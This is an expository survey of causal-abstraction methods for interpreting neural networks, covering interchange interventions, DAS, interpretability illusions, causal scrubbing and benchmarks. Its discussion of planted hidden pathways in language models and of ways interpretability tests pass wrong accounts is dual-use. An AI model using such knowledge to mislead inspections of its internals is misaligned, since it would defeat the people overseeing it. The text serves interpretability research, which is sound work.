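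A small network shows why it is hard to interpret a failure on such a state. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set its weights by hand. It does the two-pairs task with 0s and 1s in place of shapes, and answers "yes" if (a, b) and (c, d) both match or both differ. Its first layer has four units:

$$u_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad u_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad u_3=\max(0,c-d),\quad u_4=\max(0,d-c)$$

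Let s = u1 + u2 and t = u3 + u4. The later layers compute |s − t| − 0.99(s + t), and the answer is "no" if the result is above zero and "yes" otherwise.

The account has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair matches. The alignment places the first variable in u1 and u2, and the second in u3 and u4. Geiger, Harding and Icard count a pair as matching if its two units are equal. The first two units are (0, 0) when a and b match, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when they differ. No input makes them (1, 1).

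Suppose an experimenter nevertheless creates this state by copying u1 alone from a source with a = 1 and b = 0 into a base with a = 0 and b = 1. The two units are now equal, so the first pair matches under the rule. If c and d also match, the account predicts "yes", but the network computes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and answers "no". If c and d differ, the account predicts "no", but the network computes 1 − 2.97, which is below zero, and answers "yes".

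On one reading, the swap has exposed a real fault in the simplified account. The later layers add the two units, so (1, 1) has the same effect as a pair that differs. A better rule would be that a pair matches if both units are zero, which predicts both answers correctly. The two rules agree on every state that an input can produce, so only an off-distribution state can show which one describes the later layers.

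On the other reading, the test itself caused the failure. The network has 16 possible inputs, and both rules predict its output correctly on all of them. The experimenter got a wrong prediction only by separating two units that the account treats as one variable, so the result is irrelevant to how the network solves its task.

The second reading is convincing here because the account never implied anything about copying u1 alone. It is less convincing for the MNIST experiment, because each retained unit in a pruned network is a separate variable, so the account does imply a prediction for every mixture of units. The score at p = 0.5 therefore counts if the account is meant to describe what would happen under any swap, but it can reasonably carry less weight if the account is meant only to describe how the network handles real images. Asiaee similarly suggests that extreme results may reflect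 out-of-distribution interventions rather than meaningful causal effects.

Grant and colleagues also think the harm depends on the claim, and they distinguish harmless divergence from divergence they call pernicious. If later layers use only the sign of a number, a swap that makes the number unusually large without changing its sign doesn't undermine a claim about where the network stores that sign. Divergence is pernicious when it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The effect may then be visible only in some contexts. In one of their examples, a signal from the context normally has to exceed 1 to change the network's answer, but after the swap it only has to exceed 0.75. A test whose bases all have signals below 0.75 would miss the change.

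It is also hard to show that no input produces a given state. The two-pairs network has only 16 inputs, so anyone can check them all. For a language model, researchers can only compare the state with those that some collection of prompts produces, and a prompt outside the collection might produce it.

### What the formal definitions require

Definitions of abstraction differ in how many of these states an account has to cover. The most general is exact transformation. The researcher chooses a set of interventions on the network and matches each with an intervention on the account, and the two models must agree on all of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the set can include off-distribution interventions, which put the network in states that no input produces.

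Constructive abstraction, the ideal behind IIA, covers only interventions that set whole aligned parts of the network. It has two versions. Beckers and Halpern, and also *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, require the translation to assign a value in the simplified account to every state a part could hold. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues leave the translation undefined for states that no input produces.

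Suppose an experimenter sets u1 to 200 and u2 to 0 in the two-pairs network. If the second pair matches, the network computes 200 − 198 = 2 and answers "no", which the account predicts only if the first pair differs. If the second pair differs, the network computes 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and again answers "no", which the account predicts only if the first pair matches. Neither value of the variable predicts both answers, so no translation passes the version of the definition that covers every state. Yet the network was built by hand to follow the account, and it does so on every input. A definition that rejects the account because of this state is too broad for most purposes.

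Interchange abstraction, the term from *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, is weaker still, since it covers only states copied from unmodified runs. Geiger, Harding and Icard's version of constructive abstraction also covers recursive interchange interventions, which copy a state from a run that has already undergone a swap. For example, an experimenter might swap a state at layer 3, run the network on to layer 7, and copy the state there into a third run.

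| Definition | Interventions that the account must predict | Does the two-pairs account pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Any set that the researcher declares | Depends on the set |
| Constructive abstraction, with a value for every state | Any state of any aligned part | No |
| Constructive abstraction, with a partial translation | States that inputs produce in a part, and states that result from earlier swaps | Yes |
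| Interchange abstraction | States that inputs produce in a part | Yes |

Even the weakest definition allows some off-distribution states, because it restricts each part separately. A swap can combine two individually ordinary parts into a state that no input produces. This happens in the disc example, and it can happen in the MNIST experiment, where every unit holds a value from a real image but the layer's combined values may not match those from any real image. For the pruned networks, disagreements at p = 0.5 therefore count as failures under interchange abstraction too.

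### The dispute over subspace patching

Off-distribution states can also make a wrong account pass. This possibility started a dispute about methods such as DAS, which swap only a subspace of the network's state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrated the problem with a toy network that has three hidden units. The following version reproduces the effect. The network receives a number x and returns it. The first unit equals x, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second unit always equals 0, and the third equals x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third.

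Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 7.

1. On the base, the units are (3, 0, 3), and on the source they are (7, 0, 7).
2. The experimenter swaps the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units. Along this direction, the source differs from the base by 2 in each of the two units.
3. The new state is (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

The swap transfers the source's answer perfectly, so an IIA test would place x in the first two units. But if the experimenter copies both units in full, the state is (7, 0, 3) and the output is still 3. The successful swap used variation in a unit that has no influence on the output to activate a unit that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

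They also propose ways to detect it. One test removes the part of the direction that has no influence on the output and repeats the swap. If the effect stays about the same, this is evidence against an illusion. In the toy network, only the second unit would remain, and swapping it does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Another test checks whether the remaining part varies across ordinary inputs.

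They found the same pattern in a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that a swap along one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while a swap of the layer's whole output slightly increased it, by 8%. This comparison isn't a reliable test by itself, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than a swap of the whole state at its site.

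Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS replied in January 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, and that the criteria for an illusion also reject explanations researchers would want to accept. They also disputed how often illusions arise in practice. This was hard to settle because nobody knows in advance which swaps in a trained network succeed for the right reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided the difficulty by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but a swap can activate them. If a successful swap stops working when the researchers switch the pathways off, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

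DAS often found the planted pathways. On a task of choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted pathways when these pushed individual neurons outside their ordinary range. On a subject-verb agreement task, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small but between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search that maximizes IIA will use a hidden pathway if one exists and is easier to use than the network's own mechanism.

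Measuring the distance between swapped states and ordinary states did not reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded through planted pathways tended to produce states closer to ordinary ones than genuine successes did. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives a geometric reason why the size of a swap is a poor guide to whether it is misleading. Swapping one direction never moves the state further than swapping the whole state does. In the toy network, the misleading swap moves the state only half as far as the complete swap does.

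Liu and Chen therefore kept each neuron in the layers after the swap within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of DAS and other standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their range. The exception was a search deliberately barred from using the main directions of variation or the direction that DAS normally finds. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of that search's successes on verb agreement depended heavily on out-of-range neurons.

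These results support Wu and colleagues' view of how common illusions are, at least for standard swaps on simple tasks. But the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It caught 80% to 94% when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range.

Researchers can also discourage off-distribution states while they search for an alignment. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for swapped states that differ from ordinary states with the same account values. In the Alpaca price experiment, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to ordinary ones without lowering the IIA. Liu and Chen instead penalized unusual activity in later layers, and tested this in GPT-2 small on the pronoun task with planted pathways. When the pathways pushed single neurons out of range, the penalty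 cut the share of successes that came mainly through them from at least 98% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, the handicapped search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still came through the planted pathways.

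## If an account fits every tested input, does it explain the network?

The misleading swaps in the subspace dispute put a network into states that it doesn't normally reach. An account can also mislead when every swapped state is ordinary and every prediction is correct. This happens when the real cause of the output always occurs together with something else in the tested inputs, so the tests can't distinguish the two.

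### An account that credits the wrong input

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, each of which is 0 or 1. An inner variable, X3, copies X1, and the output, X5, copies X3, so changing X2 never changes the output. The post then restricts the inputs to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

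The proposed account is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. Y2 stands for X3, and Y3 stands for the output. The account would summarize the model correctly if Y1 stood for X1, but the post makes Y1 stand for X2, so the account attributes the output to an input that has no effect.

This account still meets the definition of a valid abstraction. On (0, 0), all three variables are 0 in both the account and the model, and on (1, 1) they are all 1. If an experimenter runs the model on (0, 0) and sets X3 to 1, X2 stays 0 and the output becomes 1, so the translated result is (0, 1, 1). The account gives the same three values when Y2 is held at 1. The error appears only on the input (1, 0), where the model returns 1 and the account predicts 0.

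Interchange interventions on the two allowed inputs can't reveal the error either. The alignment treats the pair (X1, X2) as one part of the network, though it uses only the value of X2, so each swap copies both inputs together. Copying X2 alone from (1, 1) into (0, 0) would reveal the error, because the account would predict 1 and the model would return 0. But that swap creates the input (0, 1), which the post excludes.

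According to the post, agreeing with the model on these two inputs would not make the account valid even if no other inputs ever occurred, because researchers want to know how a model computes its output as well as which output it gives. If they find that a network adds two numbers, they can predict its output for numbers that nobody has tried. Crediting X2 leads to a wrong prediction when X1 and X2 differ.

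A commenter argued that every account is open to this kind of failure. If an account is valid on n inputs, one can number those inputs from 1 to n and build a second network that receives the number along with the input. This network ignores any number up to n but adds 1 to all its results when the number is n + 1. The account is valid for this network on the original inputs but fails once the extra input is allowed. The post's author agreed, found the result unsurprising, and said researchers should think more about which assumptions would rule out such networks.

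Another commenter defended narrow explanations. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on examples constructed to break them. The commenter thought it would be odd to refuse any explanation of the typical case, and proposed attaching a condition to the account, which in the puzzle would be "x1 = x2". The author replied that this condition makes the account's predictions correct but doesn't make it a good explanation of what the model does, even on the two allowed inputs.

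The author's reply is convincing because the accounts in the two examples fail for different reasons. The numbered network does something new on input n + 1, so its account was right about the earlier inputs, and a condition describes the account's limits accurately. In the puzzle, the model copies X1 on (1, 0), as it does on every other input, and an equally simple account that matches Y1 to X1 fits all four inputs without a condition. Adding the condition "x1 = x2" therefore keeps a wrong account when a better one is available. The researchers could have made the same mistake in the Alpaca price experiment if they had stated the first price range as a condition and never tried a second.

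### Implementing a computation and explaining behaviour

The puzzle combines two questions that Geiger, Harding and Icard separate: whether a system implements a computation, and whether citing that computation explains what the system does. On the first question, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, far too many systems count as running far too many programs. Geiger, Harding and Icard answer with a causal account, in which a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after its variables are redescribed with an invertible translation. The rotation that DAS learns is one such translation.

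They illustrate this with a circuit for the two-pairs task. One variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable in the circuit records whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree, so a researcher can replace D2 with the variable "D1 and D2 agree". This translation turns the circuit into the familiar procedure that checks each pair and then compares the results.

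The translation requires awkward interventions. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, an experimenter has to set D1 to 1 and also rewire D2 so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would deny that this circuit follows the two-step procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it does, because anyone who knows the translation can produce every result the procedure predicts. They find it hard to imagine what more an explanation could offer if the aim were to explain one fixed set of responses by one system at one time.

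By that standard, the X2 account is acceptable for a model that will only receive (0, 0) and (1, 1). But Geiger, Harding and Icard think researchers are almost never in this position. Researchers see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know about the rest, and they may also want to predict what further training will do to the system. The task usually has no sharp boundary either. So a true claim about implementation may explain little, and a good explanation should help predict what the system does in new circumstances.

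Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether both pairs have the same relation. If she follows the general procedure, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the original test didn't measure the general ability, and the state in her head that seemed to represent "same" did so only for a limited set of things.

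The LessWrong post's author prefers the account based on X1 because the X2 account misdescribes the model's mechanism. By this argument, Geiger, Harding and Icard can prefer it too, but because the X2 account predicts badly on other inputs. They would disagree only about a system that never meets a new input.

### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether good accounts help predict behaviour on new inputs. They used five tasks, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task they took an account from earlier work and used DAS to find its main variable in the model. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the account, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, adding typing errors or translating the text. These changes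 made the model less accurate, and the researchers tried to predict which of its answers were wrong.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange intervention in which the new prompt is the source.

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the state of the account's variable.
2. Copy that state into runs on several older prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
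3. Count how often the output matches the account's prediction.

A low count suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably wrong. The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from an internal state whether the answer is right. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for the price task, which the Alpaca experiment also used.

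| Method | Same kind of prompt | Different currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the account's variable | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prompts, both probes beat counterfactual simulation. When the currency changed, the probes lost most of their advantage over chance, while simulation lost little. The probe on the account's variable also did badly, so knowing where the variable is stored wasn't enough. Testing whether the rest of the network could use the state helped more. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten prompt changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On an instruction-following task with longer prompts, the model's confidence did better than simulation, at 0.931 against 0.860.

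These results support Geiger, Harding and Icard's claim that accounts with the right internal variables help with prediction. The support is limited because the changes affected only the background of each task and the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give.

In the same experiment, alignments with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared near an IIA of 1. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it answers correctly. They therefore propose correctness prediction as a second criterion for choosing between alignments with similar IIA.

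### Why a broader test is not enough

Adding (1, 0) to the test would have ruled out the X2 account. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even a test on all possible inputs would admit some bad accounts if the alignment can take any form.

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map. Sutter and colleagues consider alignments that may be any invertible function of a layer's state. Their main theorem is that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

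- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs leave a layer in the same state.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own share.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds because an unrestricted alignment can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a different network state, so the alignment can identify the input from its state and store whatever value the algorithm assigns to it. A swap combines stored values from two inputs. No single input produces that combination, so the alignment can map it back to a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers swaps between all possible inputs, so testing more inputs doesn't help.

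The theorem proves that such an alignment exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can by training small invertible networks as alignments. On the two-pairs task, linear alignments fitted the third layer of a trained network much worse than the first, as in the original DAS experiments. Non-linear alignments removed this difference and even reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. But an account in which the network copies the first object stayed at about 50% IIA with every kind of alignment, probably because the alignment networks were too small to extract that object.

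The next experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the sentence-completion task with Mary and John. The account's single variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task. Non-linear alignments nevertheless reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, task accuracy began to rise at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

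Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out sentences, but this ordinary held-out test did not reveal the problem. When the training and test sentences shared no names, IIA on the test sentences was low. The alignment had learned something about the training names, and only a change of names showed this. The choice of test inputs therefore still matters, but how much new inputs help depends on whether they differ from the training inputs in something the alignment could have memorized.

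One response is to allow only linear alignments. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear alignments improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, which makes them look more trustworthy. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and the linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. A linear restriction could also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that small recurrent networks do, but know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. If they are right about large models, the restriction does little harm at present.

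Geiger, Harding and Icard also take a calmer view of the theorem. They regard it as a method for controlling a network, at least in principle, in the terms of any suitable algorithm. It doesn't supply an explanation, because an alignment that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to extend to new inputs.

Even with simple alignments and every input tested, several accounts may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with tiny networks that compute logical functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computes "exactly one of A and B is true". This function has only four possible inputs, so there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs to test for each variable. The researchers wrote down two algorithms for the function and searched all groups of neurons for places where the algorithms' intermediate steps might be stored. They found 159 alignments with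 perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

In further networks, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 with two units per hidden layer to 3,700 with five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four didn't reduce it further. Choosing the simplest account didn't narrow the options to one either.

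Some of these accounts may be compatible. A small network can store "A and B" in one place and "A or B" in another, so an account that uses either step would describe something real. But the accounts can't each describe the complete and only mechanism. Testing their predictions can't resolve this, because there are no new inputs left to try apart from adding small amounts of noise. The paper suggests that researchers who only want to predict and control a network may not need a unique account, while those who want to know its mechanism need stricter criteria than a perfect IIA.

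### Fidelity and proportionality, condition by condition

Fidelity and proportionality both concern what a simple description may leave out. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* defines a proportional variable as one that has determinate effects while no coarser variable does. The comparison with IIA that follows is reconstructed from the definitions, and neither the philosophers nor the interpretability researchers make it themselves.

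In the network that answers whether three digits add up to at least 10, site L1 carries x + y and the base supplies z. The table compares four variables that an account could match with L1. The scores are for a test that draws all digits evenly and independently, and for accounts that make the best predictions their variables allow.

| Variable matched with L1 | Number of values | IIA | Determinate effects? | Is a coarser one enough? |
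|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Below 10" or "10 or more" | 2 | 0.888 | No | No |
| Exact sum up to 9, or "10 or more" | 11 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Exact sum | 19 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| x and y separately | 100 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Only the variable with 11 values is proportional. The one that is too coarse correctly gets a lower IIA score, but the other three all get perfect scores. Sums of 12 and 15 always lead to "yes", so an account that separates them contains detail that makes no difference to the answer, and no swap can lower its score for that.

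If an account scores 100% IIA on every pair of base and source inputs in some range, every value of its variable has a determinate effect within that range, because one value can't cover states from different equivalence classes. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) defines the "abstract invariance condition" as the assumption that all low-level interventions that count as the same high-level intervention have the same effect. The paper points out that most definitions of causal abstraction fail without this assumption. So the exact theory behind IIA already includes the philosophers' requirement that each value have a determinate effect.

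IIA relaxes this requirement in practice, because a test covers only some realizers and an average can be high despite some failures. In the example, the two-value variable has no determinate effect, yet it scores 0.888. If nine in ten bases had z = 0 and the rest were spread evenly over the other digits, it would score 0.988.

The exact theory limits excess detail only weakly, by requiring a consistent translation, and IIA doesn't enforce this requirement. L1 is in the same state for 4 + 5 and 0 + 9, so the account that keeps x and y separate violates the requirement, but it still scores 100% because IIA compares only outputs. The account that uses the exact sum passes both tests because L1 distinguishes 12 from 15, even though the later layers don't use the difference. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that without a demand for simplicity, researchers could use the network itself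 as the causal model, which would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing.

### Three ways to relate the two

On one view, fidelity is proportionality relative to a declared range. The equivalence between a perfect score and determinate effects supports this view. So does the work of Geiger and colleagues in 2021, who claimed their account of BERT only for the group of inputs where all swaps succeeded. Similarly, in McDonald's paint factory example, scarlet/cyan is an acceptable variable only while the factory makes no other colours.

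This view needs at least two changes. First, it must require the coarsest variable, because the table has three perfect scores but only one proportional variable. Second, it needs a fuller definition of what a declared range contains. The X2 account has only two values, each with a determinate effect on the output for the allowed inputs, so it would count as proportional relative to that range even though X2 doesn't cause the output. In Woodward's theory, an intervention on X2 changes X2 without changing X1, and a range that excludes (0, 1) excludes this intervention. The range must therefore list interventions as well as inputs, including interventions that change the supposed cause on its own.

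*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) measures an explanation by how much it improves the listener's expected results in some task. Its general-purpose task is a "manipulation game", in which the listener chooses a variable to change in order to alter the fact being explained, and scores a point in each possible situation where this works. In the puzzle, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the only situations that ever arise. Someone who believes the X2 account will change X2 and fail in both, while someone who has heard that X1 is the cause will succeed in both. This supports the post's claim that the X2 account is wrong even on the narrow inputs.

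A more cautious view is that fidelity is only evidence for proportionality. This fits how researchers work, because they run a finite number of swaps and want to know about the rest. A single failed swap proves that the account, as stated, doesn't hold throughout the range, but even a thousand successes don't rule out an untested realizer with a different effect. Successes are stronger evidence the less likely they would be if the account were wrong. Non-linear alignments reach 100% on random networks, so the same score on a trained network is hardly evidence. A high score from a linear alignment that fails on random networks is much stronger evidence.

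A single account's score is no evidence that the account is free of unnecessary detail, however many swaps the researchers run. They can get that evidence only by comparing accounts. In the digit network, merging 9 with "10 or more" in the 11-value variable lowers the IIA to 0.99, because the two values lead to different outputs when z = 0. Merging any two of the values from 10 to 18 in the exact sum does not change the IIA, so the distinction between them was unnecessary. The evidential view therefore works only if it covers a series of tests on coarser and finer accounts.

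One could also hold that fidelity and proportionality are different properties. Fidelity relates a small model to a network through a translation, while proportionality ranks descriptions of a cause by how well their detail suits an effect. An account can have either property without the other. The whole network is a faithful but disproportionate account of itself, and a useful coarse variable may be proportionate but score only 0.99 on IIA. Whether the missing 1% matters depends on the account's purpose, which IIA does not represent. Harding and colleagues' theory does represent purpose, because it includes the listener's goals and subtracts a penalty for messages that are long or hard to process.

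The two ideas are not entirely separate, since determinate effects are central to both. They also have similar weaknesses, so the choice of alignment doesn't distinguish them. If any alignment is allowed, nearly any account can score perfectly. Likewise, Franklin-Hall used the example of scarlet and cyan to show that if any variable is allowed, an overly specific cause can be made to look proportional. Both ideas give sensible results only when something outside them limits which variables count.

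## How should the test inputs be chosen?

Even with a simple alignment, researchers still have to choose which base and source inputs to use for the swaps. They can derive the swaps from the account, design pairs by hand, change the wording of the prompts, or search for inputs where the account fails. Each method misses some kinds of wrong account.

### Deriving the swaps from the account

Every account implies that some changes inside the network make no difference. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, makes all of those changes at once and measures how much worse the network performs. *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a network that receives three numbers. According to the account, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D checks whether either condition holds, and the third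 number and part C are irrelevant.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) agree about A, since both start with a number above 3. If the account is right, A's state on one can replace its state on the other without harm. C's state can come from any input at all. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the data set.
2. For each part that matters according to the account, draw another input at random from those that give the matching variable the same value as the reference does.
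3. For the parts that don't matter, use their states from one random input.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for the parts that feed into it, and repeat until reaching the network's input.
5. Score the resulting output against the correct answer for the original reference, and average over many references.

This sampling rule preserves the distribution of values that reach each variable of the account. If 30% of the data set starts with a number above 3, so do 30% of the references. Each replacement has the same value as its reference, so 30% of the replacements also start with a number above 3. Researchers therefore don't need to pick a swap probability, which Asiaee did for the MNIST networks.

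In the coarser account of the Boolean example, site L carries the final answer and nothing else matters. To test this account, causal scrubbing takes the state at L from an input with the same answer as the reference, and everything else from an unrelated random input. This is an ordinary interchange intervention on a random base, so with a quarter of the inputs settled, the network gives the reference's answer in 81% of runs, the same as the IIA.

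Redwood Research reports results on a scale where 100% is the unmodified model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled among the inputs. Shuffled answers would match 53% of the time here, so the coarser account scores (0.8125 − 0.53125) / (1 − 0.53125), or 60%. With three quarters of the inputs settled, the IIA is again 0.81, but the account scores only 14%, because shuffled answers now match 78% of the time. Unlike plain IIA, this scale corrects for swaps that change nothing.

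The researchers tried the method on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. The broader versions of their account recovered 88% and 84%, and the most detailed version recovered 72%. They also tested an account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. The simple account recovered 35%, and adding more routes for information raised this to 86%.

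Causal scrubbing has several weaknesses as a policy for choosing inputs:

- It needs another input with the same value. If an account concerns a text with one first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and one surname at three other positions, the data set probably contains only one such text, and no swap is possible.
- It can't separate two features that always occur together in the data set. It would therefore accept the account that credits X2 in the puzzle where X1 and X2 are always equal.
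- The more detail a variable records, the fewer swaps the account allows. An account that keeps the whole input as its variable allows none that change anything, so it always passes.
- It compares averages. If a model is right on half of its inputs, a wrong account can turn some right answers into wrong ones and as many wrong answers into right ones, and still recover 100%.

The Alignment Forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* demonstrates such cancellation in small hand-built programs whose workings are known. In the comments, one of the method's developers suggested choosing the swaps that make an account look worst, out of all those it allows, so that cancellation would no longer help a wrong account. A reply pointed out that the worst case gives less information about how wrong an account is.

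Members of the Redwood team also came to doubt the percentages. A few months later, one wrote that it was unclear whether a figure such as 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. In a later comment, one of the authors argued that researchers should judge interpretability techniques by whether they help with a practical task. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind. Its automated system finds unexpected behaviours in the real use of language models and explains them by editing the prompts and observing what changes. AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal states predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

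### Designing pairs for each variable

For every task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), the designers wrote source inputs that make different variables predict different outputs, and fixed which source goes with which base. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on the benchmark, explains that fixed pairs keep the evaluation consistent between entrants.

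One of the tasks is a multiple-choice question about the colour of a box. An account has one variable for the position of the right option and another for its letter. Suppose the base input has options A to D, with the right answer, brown, last. If the source input keeps the letters but puts brown second, swapping either variable should give "B", so the pair can't show which variable a site in the network carries. If the source also changes the letters to P, Q, R and S, the predictions differ. Swapping a site that carries the position should make the model answer "B", the base's second letter, while swapping a site that carries the letter should make it answer "Q".

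Copying the whole state at the best layer of Gemma-2-2B gave the predicted letter in 100% of swaps but the predicted position in only 77%. DAS reached 97% for the letter and 93% for the position. Without pairs that differ in both letter and position, these results couldn't have shown whether the methods separate the two.

For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, the source's ones digits don't produce a carry, so after the swap the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Half of the sources are random, and swapping in their carry changes the expected answer about half the time. The other half have the same tens digits as the base but a different carry, such as 11 + 71 for the base 17 + 75. Swapping in the carry from these always changes the expected answer, and it changes less of the rest of the state than a swap from a random source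 would. No method located the carry convincingly, and the best result was 65%, in Llama-3.1-8B.

The designers build pairs by hand because simple random sampling can leave out crucial cases. They also point out that the choice of source largely defines the task. If the source for the sentence about Mary and John replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, not whether it produces "Mary" in the first place.

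Hand-built pairs can separate only the accounts that their designers thought of. The "output month" variable in Llama-3.1-8B would have passed a benchmark of only calendar questions, however carefully the months were paired, because only ordinary additions revealed that the model stored the sum. A fixed set of pairs also encourages researchers to tune their methods to it. *MIB* tries to prevent this with a private test set, which for the task with Mary and John contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

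*MIB* and Li and colleagues exclude inputs that the model gets wrong, so that failures of the account don't get mixed up with failures of the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues against this practice for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components proposed as the mechanism for a task. A circuit that explains the model's correct answers may not explain its errors, so it should be tested on both. The calendar experiment supports this, since the sum variable explained many of the model's wrong months. It seems best to test the errors as a separate group, which keeps the information they provide without mixing the two kinds of failure.

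### New wording and searches for failures

Held-out prompts, with new names, templates or subject areas, mainly test the alignment. They exposed the non-linear alignments that had memorised names, and the change of price range in Alpaca ruled out an alignment tied to particular prices. They are less useful for detecting a wrong variable. A new template for calendar questions would still have contained only calendar questions, so "output month" would have passed again. Testing the variable requires inputs of a kind the earlier tests lacked, such as questions with answers above 12.

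uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for failures directly. They tested three published circuits by replacing the contribution of everything outside the circuit with its value on another input. They then compared the circuit's probabilities for the next word with the full model's, using a measure called the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they diverge. For each task they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs, giving a million pairs.

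| Task of the circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a description of a program | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Giving a later year than the one mentioned | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases followed patterns. In the names task, they often involved a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. In the programming task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same replacement input, and the circuit tended to predict a parameter from that input. In the years task, the circuit had no surprising failures. Its worst cases paired a late year such as 94, after which few answers are possible, with an early one such as 01.

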